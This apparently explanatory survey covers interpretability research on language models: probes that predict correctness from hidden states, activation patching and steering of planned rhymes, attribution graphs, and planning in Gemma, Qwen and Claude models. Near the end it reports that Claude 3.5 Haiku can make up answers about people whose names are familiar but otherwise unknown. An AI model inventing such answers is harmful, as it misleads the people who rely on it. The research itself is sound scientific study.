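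Ashuach and colleagues consider another explanation, that questions near the limit of a model's ability have unusual hidden states that happen to favour self-probes. They reply that this should lower both probes' scores similarly, whereas the external probes' scores fall substantially and the self-probes keep an advantage. The figures support this only weakly. For Gemma, the external probe's score falls from 0.73 on the full TriviaQA set to 0.50 on the disagreements, and the self-probe's falls from 0.75 to 0.53. Across all nine factual combinations, the external probe's score falls by only 0.004 to 0.032 more than the self-probe's. The handicap would also produce a slightly larger fall for the external probe, so this reply doesn't rule it out as the source of part of the gap.

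The mathematics results are a better defence. The researchers selected disagreements on MATH in the same way and found no self-probe advantage, so the selection rule alone doesn't create one.

To avoid selecting questions by their labels, the researcher could use all the questions and train one probe on B's hidden states and another on A's and B's together. If the combined probe predicted A's success better, A's hidden states would contain accessible information that B's lack. As a control, adding a third model's states instead of A's would show whether any additional model helps as much. The researcher could also use the embedding model as a neutral source on the disagreements, since it answers no questions and so has no successes to encode.

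### Why facts and mathematics might differ

A model can have recalled a fact, or failed to, by the end of the question. Cheang and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, describe recall in three steps. First, the early layers add attributes of the subject to the hidden states at its name. Second, attention in the middle layers carries this information to the last token. Third, the upper layers extract the requested attribute. The self-probe advantage first appears at about the depth where the second step would occur.

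Whether these steps succeed depends on what the particular model learned. For a question about where a minor painter was born, an external probe could detect that the painter is obscure, but it could not directly detect whether the target model had retrieved the birthplace.

A mathematics problem may need hundreds of tokens of working. Greedy decoding fixes the outcome in advance, but at the end of the prompt the target model hasn't yet done the steps that determine it. Its hidden state at that point can represent the kind of problem and how hard such problems tend to be, but another model can represent these just as well. If the target model later drops a minus sign, that hidden state may contain no trace of the mistake.

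To find out which parts of a question the prediction depends on, Ashuach and colleagues replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns and trained new probes on the target's hidden states. On the three factual datasets, these probes kept 54%, 75% and 74% of the original probes' improvement over guessing, so much of the prediction may depend on familiarity with the things a question mentions. On MATH, they kept 76%, perhaps because words such as "eigenvalue" reveal the topic. On GSM1K, whose word problems mention things like savings accounts, they did no better than guessing.

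Correctness also becomes easier to predict once the model has answered. *HARISSA* (2026) reports that the AUROC rose from 0.63 before the answer to 0.83 after it on medical questions, and from 0.81 to 0.92 on varied reasoning tasks. This fits the idea that some of the relevant computation happens during the response. But the increase was larger for the medical questions, which depend heavily on recall, so the results don't support a simple division between facts and reasoning.

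The two kinds of task also differed in format. Ashuach and colleagues limited factual answers to 32 tokens so that the models would give just a name or a short phrase, but allowed 2,048 tokens for mathematics. In a short factual answer, the hidden state at the end of the question often produces the first token of the answer itself. The self-probe may then be detecting how much probability the model gives that token, which Seo and colleagues' experiments also measured. In mathematics, the hidden state at the same position usually produces the first word of an explanation.

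The contrast may therefore be between immediate and delayed answers rather than between facts and mathematics. Testing sums that the model answers at once and factual questions that it answers only after a long explanation would help to separate these explanations. If the self-probe's advantage appeared for the sums and disappeared for the delayed facts, timing would be the better explanation.

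## Replacing the hidden state to see whether the response changes

The self-probe's lead on factual questions suggests that a hidden state can contain information specific to one model, but it doesn't show that the model uses that information. To test whether it does, a researcher changes the hidden state, keeps the prompt the same and compares the responses.

### Why a model may not use a signal that a probe can read

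Later parts of a network multiply the hidden state h by a matrix W of learned weights. If a vector v satisfies Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding v does not change the result. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers and every later computation used only the first. The second could encode response length perfectly, and a probe would detect this, but changing that number would not change the response.

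Information can also remain in a hidden state after the network has stopped using it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives an example from networks that count the objects in an image. These networks have tokens for regions of the image and one summary token that produces the final count. In the last layers, probes could decode the count accurately from the tokens at the objects, but patching those tokens had little effect, apparently because attention no longer passed their information on. In the middle layers, patching the same tokens did affect the count, although probes decoded it only weakly, so a low probe score doesn't prove that a signal is unused.

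### Patching one couplet

Ma and Rui worked with pairs of first lines that end in words with similar meanings but different sounds. One pair is "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and "She felt a sudden sense of fear,". Both prompts also supply the start of the second line, "and hoped that". Given the first prompt, a model might finish with "dawn would end the night". The following steps test whether the hidden state at the line break controls that rhyme:

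1. Run the model on the "fear" prompt and save the hidden state at the line break after one layer, such as layer 33.
2. Run the model on the "fright" prompt. At the line break, overwrite the output of layer 33 with the saved state. Leave the hidden states at the word "fright" as they are.
3. Let the model finish the second line. Everything it computes from the line break after layer 33 now starts from the replaced state.
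4. Look up the final word in a pronouncing dictionary. "Appear" counts as a success because it rhymes with "fear".
5. Sample 20 completions, then repeat with other layers, token positions and pairs of prompts.

Because "fright" and "fear" mean nearly the same thing, a change of topic is unlikely to explain a change of rhyme.

The position of a patch affects what we can conclude when it changes the response. When Ma and Rui patched the last word of the first line at layer 1, one completion was "and hoped that someone would appear". But an early hidden state mostly encodes the word itself, so this patch is close to editing the prompt. A model that prepared nothing in advance, and attended to the first line only when producing the rhyme, would respond the same way. A line break has no sound, so if a patch there changes the rhyme, the model must have moved information about the rhyme to that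 position and used it from there.

### A rhyme that three models encode and one uses

Before patching, Ma and Rui trained linear probes to predict the rhyming token that the model would write, on average eight tokens after the line break. They used 1,000 couplets for training and 200 more for testing. In Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model tested in each family, probes at the line break predicted the rhyme better than probes at the first token of the second line. The gap was 0.38 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter Gemma. For Qwen and Llama models of up to 8 billion parameters, it was not clearly different from zero.

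Patching gave different results across the three large models. In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the state at the line break after layer 33 produced the new rhyme in 63% of completions (confidence interval 48% to 78%). Patching the last word worked in the early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30, where patching the line break began to work. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the last word remained effective deep into the network, while patching the line break had almost no effect at any layer.

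A patch at one layer can fail because attention in a later layer copies the original rhyme back into the line break. Ma and Rui ruled this out by replacing the states at one position in all layers at once. The table shows the share of completions with the new rhyme.

| Model | All layers at the last word | All layers at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
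| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Ma and Rui then looked for the parts of Gemma-3-27B that bring the rhyme to the line break. Each layer has many attention heads, which work in parallel and can each copy information from different earlier tokens. They ranked the heads by how strongly each one attended from the line break to the last word. Patching any one head had no measurable effect, and patching the top three together had almost none. Patching the top five, all in layers 28 and 30, produced the new rhyme in 46% of completions.

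A stricter method, path patching, isolates the route from the word through the heads to the line break. The researcher first replaces only the state at "fright" and records the five heads' outputs at the line break. In a second run, on the unmodified prompt, the researcher inserts only those five outputs. This produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, about 90% of the rate for replacing the whole state. Patching random sets of heads had no effect. Patching more heads reduced the rate, to 47% with ten and 32% with fifteen.

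These patching results all come from five pairs of prompts with 20 completions each. At layer 33, the rate for a single pair ranged from 40% to 90%, so another five pairs could give a noticeably different average. Ma and Rui calculated the interval by resampling the pairs, but five pairs allow only 126 different resamples, so the interval is rough. Choosing the best of 62 layers also raises the peak somewhat. The 90% figure is even less certain, and its interval extends past 100%.

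The difference between models is better supported. Even the least responsive pair in Gemma-3-27B reached 40%, while the upper limit for patching the line break was 21% or lower in every other model and 9% or lower in the Llama family. A small effect in some Qwen models is still possible.

### Steering towards another rhyme

Steering tests the same question with more prompts. When Ma and Rui steered Gemma-3-27B at the line break in layers 30 to 40, the model produced the target rhyme 85% to 95% of the time. Steering had no detectable effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B.

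In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) steered 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They built each vector from 85 first lines for each of two rhymes, multiplied it by 1.5 and added it to one token at one layer. Steering at the last word worked in every model, and in all but the weakest it produced the target rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Several larger Qwen models don't use the line break, so size alone doesn't explain which models do.

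A vector could change the final rhyme without affecting the words before it. To check whether this happened, Maar and colleagues removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the model to finish the remaining line. If the model tends to complete "And stood for years, enduring every" with "trick" even without a first line ending in "brick", the earlier words already lead towards the rhyme.

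The earlier words in steered lines led to the target rhyme nearly as often as those in ordinary lines led to theirs, so steering had changed the earlier words too. In one example, Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". This change in the earlier words counts as planning even by the stricter definition.

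These models may represent a sound in advance rather than a particular word. When Maar and colleagues steered towards "night" or "light", which rhyme, the chance of getting the chosen word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B.

Another test used short answers to questions. Steering the models from a noun such as "eye" towards one such as "heart" at the end of a question made all 23 write "an" less often and "a" more often. However, the article is the first token of the answer and the noun comes right after it, so this involves looking only one word past the article.

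In a small experiment, Gemma 3 27B answered questions such as how many keys are left if four out of seven are lost. The answer began "Now there", so the model had to write "is" or "are" before the number. On the keys question, steering from "3" towards "1" made the model write "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When the researchers typed "is" into the prompt instead of steering, the model never wrote "1", so the vector had changed the number directly and not just by changing the verb.

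That question was unusually easy to steer. Steering changed the answer to "1" in only 9% of all the test questions with the answer "3". Steering in the other direction changed "is" to "are" in 53% of cases but never changed the number to "3", which suggests that this vector mostly encoded the grammatical plural.

### When an intervention has no effect

The failure of patching at the line break is evidence that Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B don't store a plan for the rhyme there, but they may still prepare for it elsewhere. The patch leaves the hidden states at "fright" intact, and later tokens can attend to them directly. Maar and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since steering at the last word also changed the middle of the line in Qwen and Llama models.

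A model may also hold the same information in several places. Maar and colleagues prevented later tokens in Gemma 3 27B from attending to the last word of the first line, and the model still rhymed well. It also rhymed well when they blocked attention to the line break instead. Only blocking both disrupted the rhyme. A researcher who blocked one position at a time could have concluded that neither mattered, so it is important to intervene on several positions at once.

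Testing positions together can also clarify what a successful patch at the last word means. The patch changes the state at "fright", and attention then carries the change to the line break, so the patch could affect the rhyme directly from "fright" or through the line break. The researcher can repeat the patch while holding the line break at its original values. If the new rhyme still appears just as often, the model doesn't need the route through the line break.

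Steering can also fail because the direction a probe uses to read a signal may be the wrong direction for changing it. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, h₁ = s + n and h₂ = n, where s is the signal and n is unrelated variation. A probe with direction (1, −1) computes h₁ − h₂, which recovers s exactly. If the model's next layer instead computes h₁ + h₂ = s + 2n, it does use the signal, though imprecisely. Steering along the probe's direction has no effect, because adding (1, −1) to the hidden state leaves h₁ + h₂ unchanged. Adding (1, 0), the difference between the average states for high and low s, does change the sum.

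This could explain some of the results in *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026), which tested saved copies of Pythia models of six sizes from eight stages of training. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.99 from the earliest stage onwards. But in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and stage, steering along the probe's direction affected the score of the right answer no more than steering along random directions did. Steering was harmful in four of the other five combinations and helpful in one. About two of the 48 would fall outside the range for random directions by chance, so the single helpful result is weak evidence. The paper is a preprint by one author at a company, and should carry less weight than results that several groups have reproduced.

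Xun gave the random vectors the same length as the probe's vector and added them at the same place. This makes the comparison fair, but if the vectors are too short, none of them will have an effect. The natural variation along the probe's direction grew by up to 57 times with training and model size, so a vector of fixed length became relatively weaker. Xun reports that longer vectors also had no effect, which makes it less likely that the vectors were too short. The distance between the average hidden states before the two kinds of response is a useful reference for choosing the length, because adding a vector of that length resembles a naturally occurring difference.

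### When an intervention works

A successful intervention can mislead too, by putting the model into a state that no prompt would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, using hidden states that have two numbers and naturally lie within a circle. If the circle has radius 1, both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are possible states. Patching the first number of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. They also found that three common kinds of intervention, including those based on differences of means, moved the hidden states of real networks away from their natural distribution.

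A hidden state unlike those produced by ordinary inputs can be harmless if later layers ignore the difference. But Grant and colleagues also constructed networks in which such a state activates a pathway that ordinary inputs don't, and still produces the output the researcher expected. The intervention then appears to confirm a mechanism that the network doesn't normally use.

Replacing a whole hidden state, as Ma and Rui did, avoids mixing numbers from different runs within one vector, but the combination of states is still unnatural, because a line break that encodes the rhyme of "fear" now follows the word "fright". Ma and Rui acknowledge that the state at the line break may influence the rhyme only when someone inserts it. Steering can also exaggerate a state. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, changed the rhyme in Qwen-3 models with 8 to 14 billion parameters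 by multiplying rhyme features at the end of the first line by seven.

One check is to measure how far the altered state lies from natural ones. Grant and colleagues compare the distance between altered and natural states with the distance between two samples of natural states. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much each number in the state normally varies and how the numbers vary together. It flags distances above 2 by default, but the typical distance of a natural state grows with the size of the vector. For normally distributed states with 5,376 numbers, as in Gemma-3-27B, it is about √5,376, or 73. A cutoff based on the distances of natural states outside the original sample is therefore safer than a fixed one.

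Adding random directions of the same magnitude tests whether any disturbance would have had the same effect. This control matters more for some attributes than for others. A random change is unlikely to turn a rhyme with "fright" into a rhyme with "fear", so producing the intended rhyme is already some evidence that the intervention did more than disrupt the model. But almost any damage might make a model stop early or ramble, so a change in response length is weak evidence without the control.

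Ma and Rui ran two other controls, replacing the hidden state at the last word of the first line with either zeros or a state from an unrelated sentence about the weather. In both cases, the target rhyme almost never appeared. They did not run these controls at the line break, the site of their main finding, although the random sets of heads partly serve as a control there.

The blocking experiment removes information instead of inserting it. Gemma 3 27B rhymed well when later tokens could attend to the line break but not to the last word, so the line break provides usable information about the rhyme even without a state inserted from another run. But blocking attention is also unnatural, so this doesn't show how much the model relies on the line break when both positions are available.

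### Following instructions and declining to answer

Rhymes are convenient because the target is specific and anyone can check them. *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?* (Heo et al., 2024), an early test of a broader attribute, looked for a direction in the pre-generation hidden state that predicts whether a response will follow an instruction in the prompt, such as leaving out a given word. The direction predicted this on new tasks with familiar types of instruction, but not on new types of instruction. Steering along it improved the success rate by 2 to 6 percentage points in a comparison with random directions.

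The random directions make it unlikely that the gain came only from disturbing the hidden state. But Heo and colleagues tuned the strength separately for each model and trained the probe that supplied the direction on the same data, so the gain may be smaller on new prompts. They also steered only at the last layer, where an added vector can make some next tokens more likely but can't change any earlier computation at that position that determines how the model responds.

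Their own analysis found that the direction was more closely related to the phrasing of the prompt than to the difficulty of the task or the instruction. It may therefore encode whether the prompt phrases the instruction in a way the model handles well. Moving the hidden state along this direction could improve compliance even if the model doesn't represent whether it will comply.

A model's hidden state can clearly indicate that a question is unanswerable even when the model does not decline to answer it. The SelfAware dataset contains 2,338 answerable and 1,031 unanswerable questions. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a linear probe on the prompt's last token at layer 15 distinguishes them with 97.4% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. Yet the model declines to answer only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions and 27% of the answerable ones, so its refusals seem to have little to do with whether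 a question has an answer.

Among unanswerable questions, the hidden state's signal that a question is unanswerable was slightly stronger for those the model answered (average −1.82) than for those it declined (average −1.47), on a scale where answerable questions average about +1.5. If the signal controlled refusals, the model should decline most often when the signal is strongest.

However, several of these "answers" may be reasonable. A friendly reply to "Do you like to go to the mountains?" needn't contain a false claim, and a reply to a question about the meaning of life can survey opinions. The refusal rates may also contain errors, because a model with 3 billion parameters sorted the responses into answers and refusals, and only 15 were checked by hand. The probe may detect little more than the style of the questions.

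These figures were also obtained without any intervention, so they don't show whether the signal influences refusals but is outweighed by other tendencies. Steering the hidden state towards "unanswerable", with random directions of the same length as a control, would test this. If only the "unanswerable" direction increased refusals of unanswerable questions, the model could use the signal but might normally give it too little weight. If that direction had no effect at several layers and strengths, it would be more likely that refusals depend on something else, such as how closely a question resembles those the model learned to decline in training.

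## Following a planned word through the network

Ma and Rui changed the rhyme in Gemma-3-27B by replacing the whole hidden state at the line break, so their experiment doesn't show whether that state contained a sound, a particular word or several candidates. To find out, researchers have to separate a hidden state into parts they can interpret, then follow each part's effect on later words.

### Splitting a hidden state into features

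Neurons, the individual units inside a layer's perceptron, are hard to interpret because a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things. According to *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), this is probably because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them. Researchers therefore train another network to rewrite a vector as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each number measures how active one "feature" is, and ideally each feature responds to a single concept.

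A sparse autoencoder rewrites the vector at one place in the model and then reconstructs the same vector from the list. A transcoder takes the vector h that enters a layer's perceptron and reconstructs what the perceptron outputs:

z = f(W₁h + b₁)

output ≈ W₂z + b₂

Here z is the list of feature activations, the W's and b's are learned, and f sets low values to zero. Training favours accurate reconstructions that use few features. The transcoders in Hanna and Ameisen's *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* have 163,840 features per layer.

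Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts where it is most active and the vocabulary tokens whose scores it raises most. If a feature is active in passages about accountants and raises the score of "accountant", they call it an "accountant" feature. The label is a judgement, so it can be wrong.

### Tracing one feature's effect on another

To trace a prompt, Ameisen and colleagues substitute transcoder features for the model's perceptrons. The reconstruction is imperfect, so they add back the difference between it and the real output. They also hold fixed how much each token attends to each earlier one, along with the scaling factors that the model uses to normalize its vectors. A feature's direct effect on a later feature is then its activation a multiplied by a fixed weight w:

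effect of s on t = a_s · w_st.

Suppose an "accountant" feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.8 to a later feature that promotes the word "an". A "job title" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.3 to the same feature. Multiplying activation by weight gives effects of 2.4 and 0.6, so 80% of the input to the "an" feature comes from "accountant". Repeating this calculation backwards from the word the model produced gives an attribution graph, which shows the routes from the prompt to that word. Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph to about a tenth of its nodes, which loses about 20% of the behaviour it explains.

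Attribution graphs hold attention fixed, so they show what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to cover this. The added-back errors also have no interpretation. Without them, the best set of features for a small 18-layer model reproduced the model's most likely next token on only half of the test prompts, a set that excluded the easiest cases. A graph is therefore a hypothesis, which researchers test by suppressing or strengthening the features in the original model and seeing what it writes.

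### "Rabbit" before the line begins

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They asked for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". With greedy decoding, Claude's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the researchers set out to show that Claude doesn't plan ahead. They expected it to choose the rhyme at the end of the second line, where sound and meaning would both favour "rabbit". But when they traced "rabbit" backwards, important parts of the route ran through the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. There, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". Just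 before the final word, the "rabbit" features activated others that promoted "rabbit" as the next token.

Lindsey and colleagues also traced the word "like", which Claude wrote three words before "rabbit". The "rabbit" features at the line break promoted features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", without the comparison. When they also injected a "green" feature from another poem, the line ended in "green". The same intervention at tokens other than the line break had no effect on the final word.

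To test whether this worked on other poems, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25, and the line ended in the injected word 70% of the time. In a poem that began with moonlight, Claude's second line without an injection was "Illuminating the peaceful night". Injecting "green" changed it to "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and injecting "rabbit" changed it to "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". In both, the earlier words prepare for the last one. But a line about a chatbot became "who tried to be helpful and green", where the earlier words don't prepare for "green". Both kinds of line count toward the 70%, so a high rate isn't by itself a measure of planning.

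The study is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a rhyme, but weaker evidence of how often it does. Lindsey and colleagues found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the transcoder may have missed the features, or Claude may not have planned. Across all their case studies, they estimate that the method satisfactorily explains about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the cases they published are the successes. Maar and colleagues object that nobody outside Anthropic can reproduce the results, because the model is closed. Two months after the study, Anthropic released a version of the method for open models in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

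### Why the earlier word has to change

Ameisen, who worked on the Claude study, and Hanna used the open tools on Qwen-3 models. Hanna and Ameisen define planning by two conditions on an internal representation of a later word or concept:

- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to write the word at least two tokens later.
- Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that make the later one fit.

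Hanna and Ameisen illustrate the difference with "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was, so the representation meets the first condition and probably not the second. They would call this knowing the answer early rather than planning.

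The choice of indefinite article gives a cleaner test. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. The description fits both "accountant", which needs "an", and "bookkeeper", which needs "a", so it doesn't determine the article by itself. A model that represented "accountant" but didn't use it to choose the article would tend to write "a", the more common form, and then have to write "a accountant" or switch to another noun. So if the model writes "an", and removing the "accountant" feature makes "an" less likely, the planned noun influenced the article. A correct "a" before "biologist" is much weaker evidence, because the model might have written "a" by default.

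Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, set a similar requirement that a program can mostly check. A feature counts as planning if it meets two criteria. First, it must encode a later token, meaning that the token is among those whose scores the feature raises most (the top ten in their examples). Second, it must influence what the model writes before that token. To test this, the researchers subtract the feature at an earlier position and let the model write again. The feature passes if the very next token changes, at least one token between that one and the later token changes, and the later token no longer appears in the output.

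If the feature affects the output only at the position just before the later token, Nainani and colleagues call it improvisation.

The definitions disagree in some cases. Nainani and colleagues require that the earlier words change, but not that the original words suited the planned one. An intervention that only disrupted the sentence could pass, so they exclude nonsensical outputs. They also exclude cases in which the later token already appears in the prompt. Hanna and Ameisen do require the earlier words to suit the later one, which is closer to the ordinary meaning of planning but harder to measure. On a strict reading, Nainani and colleagues' definition also rules out "an accountant", because no token separates the article from the noun, although they say the criteria work at any distance.

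### Articles and verbs in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen tested article choice on descriptions of 458 professions and objects, using five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The expected article was "a" for 353 descriptions and "an" for 105. They scored the two articles separately because a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time. Every model wrote "a" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. The two smallest models never wrote "an", the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models wrote it in some of the cases that needed it, and only the largest wrote it in more than 80% of them.

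The attribution graphs contained features for the planned noun, and these fed into features that promote the correct article. When the model had written "an" correctly, setting the noun features to zero made "an" less likely. When it had failed to write "an", multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely. Neither change had much effect on "a", which fits the idea that "a" is the default. Multiplying random active features by five did not make "an" more likely.

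Another explanation is that the "accountant" feature raises the score of "an" directly because the two words often occur together. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the noun features while holding all other features constant. The effect became much weaker, so most of the influence passes through intermediate features. They also considered whether the model treats "an accountant" as one long word, in which case choosing the article would not involve looking ahead. That is less plausible in their second task, where the model completed sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". It had to write "is" because the number that came next was 1, and "is 1" isn't really a fixed expression.

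This second task also shows that a model can work out the later word without using it to choose the earlier one. Models with 8 billion parameters or more always chose "is" correctly, and the smaller ones did badly. But when Hanna and Ameisen supplied the wrong verb, the small models still gave the right number, producing text like "there are 1 dog", so they could do the subtraction even though the result did not affect their choice of verb. On article choice, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had features for the planned noun, but far fewer were active when they wrongly wrote "a" than when they correctly wrote "an".

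This kind of look-ahead varied by language. In Spanish, the models had to choose between "el" and "la" before a noun, and none chose "la" correctly more than 60% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen found few features for the planned noun, and changing them had little effect. The Chinese test, which had only ten sentences, used measure words. These come before a noun and depend on it, roughly as "loaf" does in "a loaf of bread". Swapping in the features of another noun produced that noun's measure word in between about 20% and 52% of cases, depending on the model.

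### Longer lines

In the article task, the expected noun comes right after the article, while a couplet's final rhyme is usually several words away. Given the first lines of 985 couplets, Qwen-3 14B completed about 60% with a full rhyme. The attribution graphs showed a different process from the one in Claude. Qwen began the second line with little sign of where it would end. Near the end of the line, features that detect the approaching line ending activated and made the model attend back to the first line's last word. The rhyme's sound entered the second line only at that point. Strengthening those features early in the line made models above 0.6 billion parameters rhyme more than two tokens sooner, and suppressing them reduced rhyming to below 20%.

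Hanna and Ameisen then suppressed the original rhyme features at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another rhyme. The larger models showed forward planning by switching to the new rhyme up to 40% of the time, which is substantial given that they normally rhymed only 60% of the time. The words in the middle of the second line also changed, but they didn't seem to prepare for the new rhyme. When the researchers removed the last word from the original and steered lines and kept steering, the model was equally likely to produce the new rhyme after either one.

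Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion about the middle of the line, in Qwen and other models, possibly because they used a different test. In their test, only the second line's own words could lead to the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model, and seem to have kept the first line too. Strong steering could produce the new rhyme after almost any words, which would hide a real difference between the two lines being compared. Hanna and Ameisen's negative result is therefore weaker evidence than their graphs, which show directly that Qwen usually retrieves the rhyme late.

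A few of the couplet graphs contained features for a specific coming word, such as "night" before "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen strengthened these features while the models continued fragments of children's stories. In one story, a girl "saw a cat in the night" instead of "saw a cat and started to follow it". In another, strengthening the "dream" feature made the model write "had a recurring dream". They counted a success only if the output contained the target word, was coherent up to that word, and had earlier words that prepared for it. Larger models succeeded more often, but even Qwen-3 14B met all three conditions in only 10% of cases. The phrases are also short, so the look-ahead covers two or three words.

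Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning several tokens ahead is rare in these models. They suggest that a model learns to plan only where planning reduces its training loss enough to justify the capacity it takes up. Articles occur in nearly every sentence, much more often than rhymes. Ordinary training may also reduce the incentive to plan, because the training text always supplies the right article. A model that gives "an" a low probability has a higher loss on that token, but "an" is still in its input when it predicts "accountant". In reinforcement learning, the model writes the text itself and has to continue from its own mistakes, which could encourage more planning, though Hanna and Ameisen did not test this.

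### Planning and improvising in code

Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, which completed it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both of their criteria at any point in the line. Features promoting "habit" affected the output only at the last step, when cues from the sound of "grab it" combined with cues from the compulsion in "had to grab." The small model produced the rhyme without planning it, as Anthropic's researchers had originally expected Claude to do, so a correct rhyme is not evidence of planning.

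They then tested 60 short Python exercises from the MBPP benchmark, choosing only those that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma solved. They classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. They gave the other 36 neither label, so these counts don't measure how common planning is in code. Even within one program, the model planned some tokens and improvised others.

In one exercise, the program had to form the largest possible number from a list of digits. The model began its code with the name of the list, "digits", and then sorted it. A feature promoting "sort" was already active at the position before "digits". When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model began with "max_num =" instead, never sorted the list and failed the tests. This resembles the article case, since "digits" is a useful start only if "sort" comes next.

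Another main example is less convincing. The model had to compute tetrahedral numbers, which follow the formula n(n+1)(n+2)/6. Nainani and colleagues report that it was planning the "2" in this formula as early as the word "find" in the instructions. But "find" comes before the words "tetrahedral number", so the hidden state there can't contain a plan for that formula. Suppressing the feature did make the model switch to an incorrect recursive program. The feature may have a more general role in the calculation, which would satisfy both criteria without being a plan for this answer.

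The base version of Gemma, without instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvisation exercises but only 7 of the 13 planning ones. If the labels were unrelated to success, all six failures would fall in the planning group about 1.3% of the time. But the planning exercises may simply be harder. In the tetrahedral exercise, the base model had features for both "2" and a minus sign. The minus sign led to a wrong formula, and suppressing it produced the right one. Nainani and colleagues infer from cases like this that instruction tuning makes the model better at choosing between plans that the base model can already form.

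### Attributes with no word to trace

These studies all follow a feature to a particular word. Of the six attributes that Dong and colleagues probed, the animal introduced in a story is the closest to a particular word, and Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the signal for it affects what the model writes. They trained a similar probe on Llama-3-8B, and it predicted the animal about as well as the original probe had. They then replaced the hidden states at the end of one prompt, in every layer, with those from a prompt that led to a different animal. The model wrote the second prompt's animal in fewer than 10% of cases and kept the original animal in more than 70%.

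The data contained only four animals, so a patch that changed the animal to one of the other three at random in 30% of cases would produce the second prompt's animal in 10% of cases. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that the probed state determines the animal, although later tokens could still recover the original choice by attending to the unpatched part of the prompt. The text before the animal's name doesn't suggest backward planning either, since "A small, curious" can introduce a fox, a cat or a mouse.

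Correctness is even harder to study this way. If a model is about to answer "Vienna", a researcher can look for a "Vienna" feature and trace it. But whether "Vienna" is correct depends on the question, so no vocabulary token stands for "this answer will be wrong". The criterion of encoding a later token therefore can't be applied, and it isn't clear which earlier words would have to change.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing back from a direction in the hidden state instead of from a word. To study correctness, one could take the direction from a probe, and the graph would show which features raise the probe's prediction. If most of these features represented famous people, the probe would probably be detecting familiarity. The graph would explain what the probe detects, but a separate intervention would be needed to test whether the model uses it.

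The nearest existing result concerns whether Claude 3.5 Haiku attempts an answer. Anthropic reports that features for declining to answer are active by default, and that features for familiar names suppress them. Strengthening the "known answer" features made Claude answer that Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to it, plays chess. These features do cause a broad attribute of the response, but that attribute is whether Claude attempts an answer, not whether the answer is correct. Claude can also make up an answer without any intervention when a name is familiar but it has learned nothing else about the person, because the familiarity features still suppress the refusal.

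## Response length taken through every test

Response length is a good attribute for checking the five claims in order, because a program can label it exactly by counting tokens, and *How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) both probes and steers it. Like correctness, however, length has no vocabulary token to trace.

### Predictors built for scheduling

Much of the work on predicting length comes from engineers who run models for many users at once. Suppose one request needs 500 tokens, another needs 50, and the server handles them one after the other. If the long one goes first, they finish after 500 and 550 steps, or 525 on average. Running the short one first lowers the average to 300. A rough estimate of each length in advance therefore helps the server order requests to reduce the average wait.

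An early way to predict response length was to ask the model. Wang and colleagues report that in 2023 Zheng and colleagues prompted or tuned models to estimate the length of their own responses. Other systems gave the prompt to a small, separate text encoder.

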